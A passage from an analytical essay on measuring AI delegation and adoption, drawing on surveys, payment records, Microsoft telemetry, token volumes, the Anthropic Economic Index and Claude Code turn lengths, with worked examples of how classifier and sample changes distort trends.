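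A July 2026 poll for the research group Epoch AI came closer to measuring delegation itself. Ipsos (2026) asked a random sample of 1,103 American workers which tasks they delegate to AI instead of to other people, so the question also covers the replacement of human help. With a sample of that size, each percentage is uncertain by about three points either way, and the poll would have to be repeated for several years to show a gradual trend. It also relies on workers noticing what they have delegated. They notice best when they choose to type a request, and would not think of a decision that their employer's software made before a file reached them.

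The Bank of England already asks financial firms how many of their uses of AI involve autonomous decisions. National statistics offices could improve their own surveys by asking all kinds of businesses a narrower version. They would name a decision that nearly all firms make, such as whom to interview for a job or whether to grant a refund, and ask in how many of the last hundred cases a person changed the answer that software proposed. It would also be useful to know which firms could not answer. Because the question need not mention AI, it would still make sense in 2056, whatever people called the software by then.

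## Payments, device records and computing volume

When a firm pays for a chatbot or an employee visits the chatbot's website, this leaves a record even if the manager who answers surveys doesn't know about it. Companies that process payments or supply operating systems hold millions of these records, and several now publish measures of AI use based on them. These measures don't depend on what people remember or what they call the technology, but they cover only the company's own customers.

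### Firms that pay for AI

Ramp provides businesses with payment cards and bill-payment software. Its models read the text of the receipts and bills that customers upload. LPL Financial's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here* explains that a firm counts as an adopter once a merchant's name or a line item shows that it bought an AI product. The line items matter because a large software supplier can bill for AI and other products on one invoice.

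Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 50,000 businesses, puts the share paying for AI at 50.4% in March 2026. The Census Bureau's survey gave 18.9% for the same month. TechInformed reports that the two figures had risen to 56% and 22% by July.

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, long blamed the gap between Ramp's and the Census Bureau's adoption figures on the Bureau's question, which asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's own test interviews, in which some respondents who answered no turned out to use AI for hiring or accounting. But most of the gap remained after the Bureau widened its question in November 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports 45% adoption for that month. The gap would have been 35 points using the old question's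 last reading of about 10%, and it was 28 points with the new question, so the wording explains roughly a fifth of the original gap.

Ramp also counts only paid use, which should narrow the gap between the two measures because it leaves out free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI bundled with other software. Kharazian warns that the index probably undercounts Google's Gemini, which many firms get at no extra charge with their office software. Free use is considerable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid, and notes that most of the tools cost little or nothing.

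Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between Ramp's customers and other firms. Ramp concedes that its customers are more "tech-forward" than the typical American business. In March, 77% of its technology firms paid for AI, against 28% of its hotels and restaurants, the lowest share of any industry. Even 28% is well above the Census rate for the whole economy, so reweighting Ramp's data to match the national mix of industries could not close the gap. Ramp's customers must also differ from other firms in their own industries. For example, a restaurant that uses expense-management software is presumably not typical of restaurants. Ramp argues that actual adoption is probably higher than its index because of free tools, but that applies to its own customers, not to American business in general.

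Bank records give a less selective sample, since nearly every firm needs an account. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments from 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts. About 12% of them paid for generative AI in 2025, up from 6% in 2024 and 4% in 2023. The 2025 figure is about a quarter of Ramp's, though both are based on payments. Some of the difference arises because Ramp's sample includes large companies, while the bank's includes many firms with no employees. But the bank counts firms that paid at any time in the year, which should raise its figure.

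The bank's other definitions show how much a payment series can depend on its compilers' choices. The bank calls a firm an "adopter" if it has ever paid for AI and a "user" if it paid in the period in question. The number of adopters therefore wouldn't fall even if every firm cancelled its subscriptions. The bank also defines an AI service by what people most widely accepted as one in each year, which mostly meant marketing tools in 2019 and chatbots and similar tools by 2025. This is a sensible way to describe each year, but it means that what the series measures changes over time.

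The nearly thirteenfold acceleration in adoption that JPMorganChase reports, its best-known result, mainly reflects when each group of firms entered the data. Firms that first appeared in 2019 took 77 months to reach 10% adoption, while those that first appeared in 2025 took six. If the months are counted from January of each group's first year, all seven groups passed 10% between December 2024 and July 2025. Old and new firms started paying at about the same time, when useful products had become cheap, and by then the 2019 firms had been in the data for six years.

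### Saturation and spending per employee

In June 2026 Ramp redesigned its index because, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share of businesses using AI "is rapidly approaching 100%". That was premature, given that Ramp's own figure for July was 56%, but saturation is a real problem. Once nearly every firm pays for at least one AI service, the share of adopters stops rising, even if those firms go on to hand over ten times as much work. Ramp reports that 99.5% of its own staff use AI, so that share can hardly rise further.

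Saturation also makes a series hard to interpret long before it reaches the ceiling. The last firms to adopt are usually the least interested, so growth slows as they become the only ones left. A flattening line may reflect saturation, firms' loss of faith in the technology, or noise. When Ramp's figure did not change in November 2025, Kharazian considered whether a bubble was popping, but the figure rose by 1.6 points the next month.

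Ramp now focuses on intensity, measured as monthly AI spending per employee. In July 2026 the median firm that paid for AI spent $12 per employee, while the median among the top 1% of such firms spent $7,401, about 620 times as much. A yes-or-no measure of AI adoption would count these firms equally. A ten-person firm would spend $12 per employee if it bought six $20 subscriptions. The top firms mostly pay for other things, such as coding agents and large volumes of tokens. When Ramp launched the new index, it noted that even these firms spent less per employee than half an engineer's typical salary, so the measure has much room to rise.

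However, spending at the median firm is a poor guide to spending on the median worker. According to TechInformed, firms with fewer than 25 employees spent $23 per head and firms with 100 or more spent $3. Since the large firms employ far more people, most workers in Ramp's sample are probably at firms that spend closer to $3.

The top 1% is also a small and unstable group, perhaps 400 firms. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that their spending fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. The July figure was first published as $7,401, which would have made the fall less than 3%, but late transactions raised it. They may well raise August's figure too. Ramp also defines AI spending differently from the Atlanta Fed (2026), so their amounts would not match even for the same firm. Ramp includes subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented processors, whereas the Atlanta Fed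 told the firms it surveyed to include hardware, worker training and IT support.

A more basic objection is that spending on AI can be very small even where AI replaces a lot of human work. Ramp's spring report summarises a study of businesses that moved work from freelancers to AI. The median business saved 70% of the cost. The quarter that had spent most on freelancers saved 97%, so an index of AI spending would record only about $3 for every $100 they stopped spending on freelancers.

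The missing $97 is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because their argument depends on whether institutions still need human labour. Payment records can show it. On Ramp, freelance marketplaces' share of business spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 have since stopped. The period starts a year before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not explain the whole decline. Still, a series tracking what firms pay people for a given kind of work has a clearer link to the harm than one tracking what they pay for AI.

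Seeing how AI spending relates to employment requires joining payment records to staff records. Ramp did this for 21,559 American firms and found that heavy AI spenders increased their headcount by 10% in the two years after adoption, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Ramp warned, according to TechInformed, that adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms. The result therefore doesn't show that AI creates jobs, but it does mean that rising AI spending at a firm can't be taken as a sign that the firm needs fewer people.

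### Microsoft's estimate for whole populations

Ramp and Chase can observe only firms, and American ones at that. Microsoft has tried to measure people, in 147 economies, starting from telemetry, the data that Windows computers automatically send about their own use. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the method in outline as

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (mobile scaling factor)

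The full calculation takes five steps.

1. Microsoft takes Windows users who share diagnostic data and calculates what fraction visited any of 19 AI tools, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of activity in the month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) clarifies that the 90 minutes refer to all activity, and that one visit to an AI tool is enough.
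2. Where unusually few users share their data, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the global average. The fewer who share, the more weight the average gets.
3. It estimates the number of computers and tablets per working-age person by dividing active Windows devices by Windows' market share and then by population. It rescales the result so that the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and the country at the 90th percentile gets 1.
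4. It multiplies by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic to estimate AI use on phones, adds the two together, and subtracts an estimate of the people who use both.
5. It applies the result to everyone aged 15 to 64.

Microsoft's reports also list internet access among the adjustments, but the published formula has no such term. Misra and colleagues use internet access only for a separate figure, the share of people online who use AI. In Zambia, 34% of people online use AI, compared with 12% of the whole working-age population.

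A hypothetical example shows how much the adjustments matter. Suppose that 40% of a country's observed Windows users use AI, that the global average is 20%, and that the country's users share data half as often as the average. The country's device factor is 0.55 and its mobile ratio is 1.5.

Blending: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

Computers: 30% × 0.55 = 16.5%

Phones: 16.5% × 1.5 ≈ 24.8%

Together: 16.5% + 24.8% − (16.5% × 24.8%) ≈ 37.2%

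The last line assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more or less likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and say it could cause a slight overestimate. In this example the overestimate could be larger. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true share would be 24.8%, and the published figure would be about 50% too high. The real overlap lies somewhere between these two cases, and Windows telemetry can't measure it.

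The device factor causes a different problem because it depends on device ownership in other countries. Suppose the lowest ratio is 0.02 devices per person, the 90th percentile is 0.82, and this country has 0.42, which gives the factor of 0.55. If richer countries buy more tablets and the 90th percentile rises to 1.02, this country's factor drops to 0.46 and its estimated AI share falls from 37.2% to 31.6%, even though nobody there has done anything differently. A change in Windows' privacy settings could have a similar effect through the blending step. These faults are worse for a long-run series than a wrong level, because a constant error leaves the trend intact.

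Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives a figure of 31.3% for the United States, which looks too low. Gallup found in the same quarter that half of employed adults used AI in their jobs. Roughly seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so Gallup's figure implies that about 35% of working-age Americans use AI, before counting students or people who use it only at home. Gallup's occasional users may account for some of the difference.

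Microsoft reports that the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI rose from 16.3% in the second half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 18.8% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). If each figure is an average over its period, both rises were about a third of a point a month. The first, of 1.5 points, took about four and a half months, from the beginning of October to the middle of February, and the second, of 1.0 point, took three.

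1.5 points ÷ 4.5 months ≈ 0.33 points a month

1.0 point ÷ 3 months ≈ 0.33 points a month

On that reading, the pace didn't change. It had been slower in 2025, at 0.2 points a month between the first and second halves of the year.

American coverage of the same release made a similar mistake. The American share rose from 31.3% to 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), but MediaPost's headline was *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The country's rank did stay the same, at 21st.

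Telemetry reacts quickly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, Misra and colleagues saw China's AI user share rise from 8% to 20% within months, though they caution that their coverage of China is partial. However, the measure doesn't capture how intensively people use AI, and it relies on people visiting AI tools, so it leaves out an agent that works overnight on a server. If people start handing over whole jobs instead of typing requests, visits could fall as delegation rises.

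### Tokens, computing capacity and electricity

Agents use tokens, processors and electricity whether or not a person is present. These quantities are closer to physical measurements than any count of users, and none has a foreseeable upper limit. A kilowatt-hour will be the same in 2056 as it is today, and power companies meter it for their own reasons. Volume also shows growth that adoption rates do not. Between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI nearly doubled, while their average monthly spending on tokens grew thirteenfold.

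Spending is only a rough guide to volume because prices change so much. Ramp's customers paid an effective price of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by late summer. That 41% drop meant the same budget bought 69% more tokens (1.15 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.69), which explains how spending per employee at the top firms could fall in August while token volume, according to Ramp, was still growing.

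The effective price is the average firms pay across the mix of models they use, so it falls when suppliers cut their prices and also when customers switch to cheaper models. Both happened in 2026. The most advanced models' share of tokens dropped from a peak of 53% to 45% as some businesses made standard models their default.

Counting tokens directly would avoid the price problem but not the others. Suppose the loan office's software settles 900 applications a month throughout, and only the technology changes. At first the software uses 2,000 tokens per application. Then the supplier introduces a model that works through each case at length before answering and uses 10,000. Later, prices fall, as they did for Ramp's customers, and the energy needed per token halves. Finally, the office finds that short answers were good enough and goes back to them.

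| Situation | Loans decided by software | Tokens | Monthly bill | Electricity (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 900 | 1.8 million | $2.07 | 100 |
| Long reasoning | 900 | 9 million | $10.35 | 500 |
| Long reasoning, lower price, less energy per token | 900 | 9 million | $6.12 | 250 |
| Short answers, lower price, less energy per token | 900 | 1.8 million | $1.22 | 50 |

In this example, tokens vary by a factor of five, the bill by more than eight and electricity by ten, while the amount of delegation stays the same. Even at its most expensive, deciding 900 people's loans costs less than the $12 that the median firm spends on AI for one employee. Volume weights each task by the computing it needs, and many decisions that matter greatly to someone need very little. A programmer whose agents rewrite the same file all afternoon would add far more to any total than the loan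 office.

Computing capacity is also hard to interpret because companies build it ahead of demand. Stanford HAI reports that the big cloud providers have sped up their capital spending, which shows what they expect to sell rather than how much capacity is in use. A data centre that goes from 40% to 80% busy does twice the work with the same chips, so an outsider counting chips would miss the increase. Some of that work is training models that nobody has yet delegated anything to.

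Data-centre electricity use has the same limitation. It also includes power for web search, video and storage, and misses AI that runs on people's own phones and laptops. The number of decisions a kilowatt-hour can power changes over time, whereas a given concentration of carbon dioxide traps practically the same amount of heat in any year. If efficiency improves faster than use grows, electricity consumption could even level off while people hand over more decisions every year.

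Statisticians could adjust token volume for changes in the number of tokens each task takes, much as they adjust spending for inflation. A national laboratory could keep a fixed set of tasks, such as summarising a contract, fixing a known software fault and scoring a sample loan file, and measure each year how many tokens commonly used models need to complete them. If total volume had risen tenfold and the reference tasks took five times as many tokens, the amount of work would have roughly doubled.

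The correction would be only approximate. Over time, the reference tasks would represent less of what people ask for, so the laboratory would have to replace them gradually, running old and new tasks together for a period, as statisticians do when products disappear from a price index. The laboratory would also need auditable token totals, broken down by type of work, from the companies that run the models, and they have commercial reasons to keep these figures private.

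## Records of conversations with AI systems

Token totals measure how much text people and models exchange, but not what the people wanted done. Companies that run chatbots can learn this because the conversations pass through their servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published summaries of such conversations since February 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. The sixth release came out in June 2026, when Anthropic last updated the Index's dashboard. The Index's best-known number, the automation share, is closer to a regular public measure of delegation than anything in surveys or payment records.

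### From transcript to statistic

For the first release, described in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sampled about a million conversations from free and individually paid accounts on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. They then used the company's Clio tool, in which a Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it. The researchers saw only totals, and they left out any task that appeared in fewer than 15 conversations or came from fewer than five accounts.

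One of the questions is which occupational task the conversation resembles. The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. The database has nearly 20,000 tasks, too many to compare at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. The model chooses a broad branch, then narrower ones until it reaches a single task. The most common task in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of chats.

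Because the label describes the task rather than the person, a question about nutrition may count as a dietitian's work even if the person asking is planning dinner.

Task labels also measure how widely AI has spread. In the first release, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. By November 2025 the figure was 49%, but it combines all releases, so a task stays counted once it has appeared. Like JPMorganChase's count of "adopters", the figure would not fall even if people stopped using Claude for half of those tasks.

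### What counts as automation

The classifying model also assigns each conversation to one of five patterns, which Handa and colleagues group under two headings.

| Group | Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | The user hands over a complete task with minimal interaction | Put this document into a given format |
| Automation | Feedback loop | The model completes a task, guided by feedback from the environment | Fix this script; now it gives a different error |
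| Augmentation | Task iteration | User and model refine the work together | Draft a marketing plan; now add some figures |
| Augmentation | Learning | The user wants knowledge or an explanation | Explain how neural networks work |
| Augmentation | Validation | The user wants their own work checked or improved | Is the logic of this database query right? |

The automation share is the share of conversations in the first two patterns. It depends heavily on the boundary between a feedback loop and task iteration, which Anthropic has described differently over time. In 2025, its example of a feedback loop was a user who passes error messages back to the model. In June 2026, its example was a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual. Under the 2025 definitions, that looks more like task iteration, which counts as augmentation. If the classifier's instructions changed along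 with the example, some conversations were reclassified from augmentation to automation without any change in what people do.

Even with a settled boundary, the patterns describe how the user and the model divided the work in the chat window, and this is only loosely related to who made the decision. Handa and colleagues point out that users may edit a response after copying it elsewhere, so some "directive" conversations are collaborations. The opposite error matters more for disempowerment. Someone who asks for an explanation of two job offers and then takes whichever one the answer favoured has delegated a large decision, yet the conversation counts as learning. *Who's in Charge?* looks for that kind of deference directly.

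### The automation share, release by release

Anthropic publishes separate figures for chat and for its API, the interface through which businesses' own software sends requests to the model.

| Release | Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 43% | 57% | – |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | about 43% | 57% | – |
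| September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | 44% | 53% | sharply lower |

The shares in the first two rows add up to 100%. Those in the later rows add up to slightly less, because a few per cent of conversations fit none of the patterns. Anthropic (2026) recalculates the first release on the same basis as the later rows, giving 41% automation and 56% augmentation. The June 2026 report defines the automation share and uses it to compare users, but gives no headline figure for it.

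August 2025 is the only month in which automation exceeded augmentation in chat. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) traced the rise to directive conversations, whose share had grown from 27% to 39% in eight months. They suggested the models had become better at getting things right the first time, or users had become more confident about handing over whole tasks. Three months later, the directive share had fallen to 32%. Anthropic said the August spike had overstated the pace of change, though it still saw an underlying upward trend. It suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory might have encouraged collaboration.

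Feedback loops, the automation share minus the directive share, made up 14% of chats in the first release, 10% in August and 13% in November. Part of the August rise in directive use therefore came from a shift within automation. This would happen if a model made fewer errors, because users with no errors to report have no reason to reply, and feedback loops become directive conversations without any change in delegation. A better first draft can also turn task iteration into a directive conversation, which raises the automation share even though the user wanted the same thing as before.

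The largest change in API traffic came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) reports that automation "decreased sharply". It gives no figure for the API, and neither does Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which gives the chat figures for that month. The fall is more likely to reflect how Anthropic counts API use than a sudden move by businesses to collaborate with the model through their software. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits each job into many small calls. Each API record is one request and one response, with nothing to link it to the rest of the job, so a call from the middle of a job may look like iteration with a person even though the model is exchanging messages with software. PPC Land, a trade publication, also attributes the fall to how workflows are classified.

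If that is right, the automation share fell because more work had gone to an agent, though a reader would conclude from the number that less had.

### When the classifier changes

Anthropic has changed the model that classifies conversations with almost every release. The first release used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the second, Anthropic (2025) switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the newer model scored better on internal accuracy checks, and also stopped filtering out conversations unrelated to work. The third release used Sonnet 4 and the fourth used Sonnet 4.5.

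Appel and colleagues showed the effect by running the August 2025 conversations through both the new classifier and the old one.

March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about 43%

August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 45%

August 2025, Sonnet 4: 49%

The published share of automation rose six points between March and August, about four from the new classifier and two from changes in the conversations. The two-point rise is probably real, since the shift towards directive use appeared across a wide range of occupations. But the September report's notable finding, that automation exceeded augmentation for the first time, depended on which model labelled the conversations.

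The fall in November has the same problem. The published share dropped by four points when the classifier changed from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 labels conversations as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the August figure on the new basis would be 45%, and there would have been no fall. Anthropic notes the change of classifier and says that such effects tend to be modest. An effect of four points is modest against a level of 45%, but it could account for the whole fall. The evidence so far is compatible with a small rise in the chat series in the first half of 2025 and almost no change since.

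Each improvement in the classifier's accuracy also breaks the series, because results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. A fixed set of conversations, labelled by people, could serve the same purpose as NOAA's reference gases. Every new classifier would have to score this set before replacing the old one.

### Complexity, success, purpose and autonomy

In January 2026 Anthropic added five kinds of measure, again by having the model answer questions about each conversation. The measures of task complexity are how long a competent person would need without AI, how long the work took with AI, and whether the user brought several tasks at once. The measures of skill are how many years of education a reader would need to understand the prompt and the response, and whether the user could have done the task alone. The other three kinds cover whether the task was for work,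 coursework or personal use, whether it succeeded, and how much autonomy the user gave the AI.

| November 2025 | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Use for work | 46% | 74% |
| Task succeeded | 67% | 49% |
| Estimated time without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

Anthropic checked the new classifiers against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. It describes the results as right in direction but not exact. For the success measure in particular, Claude judges its own conversations, and it must do so before anyone has used the output, for example by running code or sending a letter.

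Autonomy is the measure closest to the kind of delegation this field needs to track. It rates how much of the decision-making the user leaves to the model, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Anthropic illustrates how it differs from automation with a request to translate a paragraph into French. The user hands over the whole task, so the conversation is directive, but the model has little to decide because the original text determines nearly everything. API traffic is far more automated than chat, yet API users give the model less autonomy on average. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in chat between November 2025 and February 2026, when the automation share fell by one percentage point while, according to PPC Land, mean autonomy rose slightly from 3.38 to 3.41.

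For a long-run series, autonomy is more closely linked to the harm but has a worse unit. An average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although they may differ in size. The meaning of "extreme" also depends on expectations. A classifier trained in 2025 might give a 5 to software that plans and builds a website from one sentence, while one trained in 2035 might give it a 3 because building a website may by then seem a small task to delegate. The average could then stay near 3.4 for decades while people delegated more and more to AI.

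### The same tasks in a different product

The June 2026 report has the most informative result in the Index so far, because it compares products at the same time with the same classifier. Anthropic sorted conversations by what they produced, such as a script, a blog post or a translation, and compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for people who don't program. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average.

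Two things could produce that gap. People might bring Claude Code the kinds of work that need more judgment, or they might leave more to the AI on the same kind of work. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to the second:

0.37 × 2/3 ≈ 0.25 points from fuller delegation of the same tasks

0.37 × 1/3 ≈ 0.12 points from a different mix of outputs

Blog posts are an example of fuller delegation in Claude Code. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces one.

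The choice of model explains some of the difference, since 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations on the mid-range Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points.

Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems plausible, but nobody assigned people to products at random. Someone who writes blog posts in a coding agent is unusual among bloggers and may delegate heavily in any product. A person who gives only a single prompt also hasn't necessarily given up the important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that people still make most of the planning decisions in a typical coding session.

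### When the mix of products changes

If people delegate more to agents than to chat, a move from chat to agents raises overall delegation even when habits within each product stay the same. For example, if 45% of chats and 80% of agent sessions count as automation, and agent sessions grow from 10% to 50% of all use, the automated share of all use would rise from 48.5% to 62.5%.

Before: 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 80% = 40.5% + 8% = 48.5%

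After: 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 80% = 22.5% + 40% = 62.5%

The total goes up by 14 points. A series built on chat alone would read 45% in both years.

The total can rise even when automation falls in both products. If automation dropped by five points in each product, to 40% and 75%, the total after the move would be 57.5%, still nine points higher than at the start. Someone who looked only at the two products would report that automation had fallen. The total is the right measure of how much people hand over, and the separate series mainly help explain why it changed.

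Chat can also mislead by losing its most automated work. Suppose that 20 of every 100 chats are about coding, with 65% automation, and the other 80 have 40%:

(20 × 65% + 80 × 40%) ÷ 100 = 45%

If all coding moved from chat to an agent, the automated share of chats would fall to 40% even though nobody delegated less. Anthropic reports that coding tasks have been migrating from chat to the API since August 2025. This has probably lowered the published share by a percentage point or less, because the automated share of coding chats was only somewhat above average and most coding tasks have stayed in chat. The effect will grow if the migration continues.

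A total requires a common unit, and there isn't an obvious one. A three-hour agent session and a request for a synonym each count as one conversation. API records have the opposite bias, because one coding job may become hundreds of calls. Weighting by tokens would favour whatever work needs the most computing. The June release also reports chat and Cowork together, so the category that used to mean chat now includes an agent.

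Changes in the mix of users can also affect the automation share. In February 2026, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to give directive instructions, according to PPC Land. Anthropic had earlier guessed that experienced users would automate more. Users in countries with less Claude use per person also delegate more, even after allowing for differences in tasks. An advertising campaign or a launch in a new market could therefore raise the automation share for a while, even if existing users kept using Claude in the same way.

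Anthropic's February sample overlapped with a Super Bowl campaign that brought in many casual users, and with school holidays in some countries. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats in three months. Until then, each release had relied on about a week or two of data, so seasonal changes could be mistaken for long-run trends. Anthropic has since begun to sample continuously. In the new data, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions reach eight times their usual level on the day before the US filing deadline. A few years of such data would let researchers remove the seasonal pattern, as they do for carbon dioxide measurements.

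### Asking the users

Conversation logs cannot show what happens to people after the conversation ends. In April 2026, Anthropic began a survey of Claude users and linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to their own usage, based on up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June.

Respondents who delegated more, as measured by their automation share, were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job over the next year, as well as the meaning and autonomy of their work. Over a third of all respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within 12 months. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

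Anthropic also asked about learning, which is the closest the Index comes to measuring the stock of dependence. Overall, 68% said that they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. This is some evidence against the idea that handing over tasks stops people learning, but it is weak, because people judge their own skills badly and may not notice a loss until they have to work without help. Anthropic says that the data do not rule out skill erosion. Testing the same people without Claude would give much better evidence than asking for their opinions.

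The sample is also a long way from the workforce. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, against 4% of American employees, and 23% were managers, against 7%. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, whose automation share was 7.3 points lower than that of men in similar occupations. If women made up half of the group and that difference held, the group's average would be nearly three points lower:

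(50% − 12%) × 7.3 ≈ 2.8 points

That is more than the chat series moved between November 2025 and February 2026.

### OpenAI's figures and an independent sample

When the Index began, Anthropic hoped that other companies would release similar information, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). OpenAI did so in September 2025 with *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, including David Deming of the Real-Time Population Survey. Like the Index, the paper used a model to classify messages that no person read, but it used different categories. It classified 49% of messages as "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% as "doing" (requesting a finished output) and 11% as "expressing". Among messages about work, the share of "doing" was 56%.

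OpenAI's 40% and Anthropic's 45% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. If a user asks for a cover letter and then spends ten messages improving it, OpenAI would classify every message as "doing", while Anthropic would classify the whole conversation as task iteration, a form of augmentation. Because OpenAI counts messages, long conversations also weigh more in its figure.

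Both companies' data show non-work use growing as a share of the total. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025, and personal use of Claude chat rose from 35% to 42% in the three months to February 2026. As chatbots reach more people, work makes up a smaller part of their use, so an average over all conversations is less informative about jobs. "Asking" also grew faster than "doing" on ChatGPT, which does not support the idea that chat users everywhere were moving towards delegation in 2025.

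Independent samples are scarce because the companies own the logs. The best known is *WildChat*, a collection of a million conversations that Zhao and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish them. People who want a free and anonymous chatbot are hardly typical, so the collection is a poor guide to how the public uses AI. It is useful because anyone can score it again with any classifier. OpenAI's researchers used conversations from it to compare their classifiers with human judgment. If Anthropic and OpenAI both ran their classifiers on the same public conversations every year, outsiders could see how much of a change in the reported results came from the classifier, and could estimate how many "doing" messages correspond to automation.

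### One company's users

Anthropic releases its aggregate data with each report, and outsiders have used them. One wrote a software package, *aieconindex*, that retrieves the tables in a tidy form. In 2026 Anthropic also let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude usage. Neither Ramp nor Microsoft is this open. But outsiders can only recalculate from Anthropic's labels. They can't check whether a conversation was directive without the transcript, which must stay private, so the Index only partly passes the test of open checking.

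The data on Claude use have narrower coverage than the sample sizes suggest. The chat figures leave out companies' team and enterprise accounts, and the API figures leave out businesses that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Around 35% of the chats involve computing or mathematical tasks. Researchers could reweight the data to match the workforce, but the nurses who use Claude would still not be typical of all nurses, just as the restaurants in Ramp's data are not typical of all restaurants. A sample of a million conversations has very little sampling error, but its size does not reduce this selection bias.

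Within those limits, the Index can show things that no survey can, such as the drop from 13 rounds to one prompt when the product changes. Such comparisons between tasks or products at the same moment are more reliable than the trend, because they use the same classifier and draw on the same company's users.

The loan office shows how wrong the trend could be. Suppose its software sends each application to Claude through the API. Anthropic's traffic would include 900 directive requests a month whether or not an officer checks the answers, because any checking happens elsewhere. If the software's supplier then switches to a cheaper model from another company, those 900 monthly decisions would disappear from Anthropic's records, even though applicants would still get their answers from a machine.

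## Records of AI agents at work

An AI agent edits files and runs commands itself, so its log records every action in order and every point at which a person approved, refused or stopped one. A chat log records the model's answer but not what the user does with it. Agent logs therefore show more directly than chat logs or surveys how much an AI does and decides before a person steps in. Most of these logs come from programmers, who took up agents first.

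### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long individual turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

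The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that heavy users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work.

The later fall may be weak evidence of a change in anyone's habits, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose users run a million turns in one week, and 1,000 of them last more than 45 minutes. If new users then add another million turns, all of them short, the share lasting more than 45 minutes halves even if the existing users' habits stay the same.

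Before: 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1% of turns last more than 45 minutes

After: 1,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.05%

The 99.9th percentile of turn length drops below 45 minutes, though the original users run as many long turns as before, so a count of long turns would not have fallen. One explanation Anthropic offers is the influx of new users. Another is that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks.

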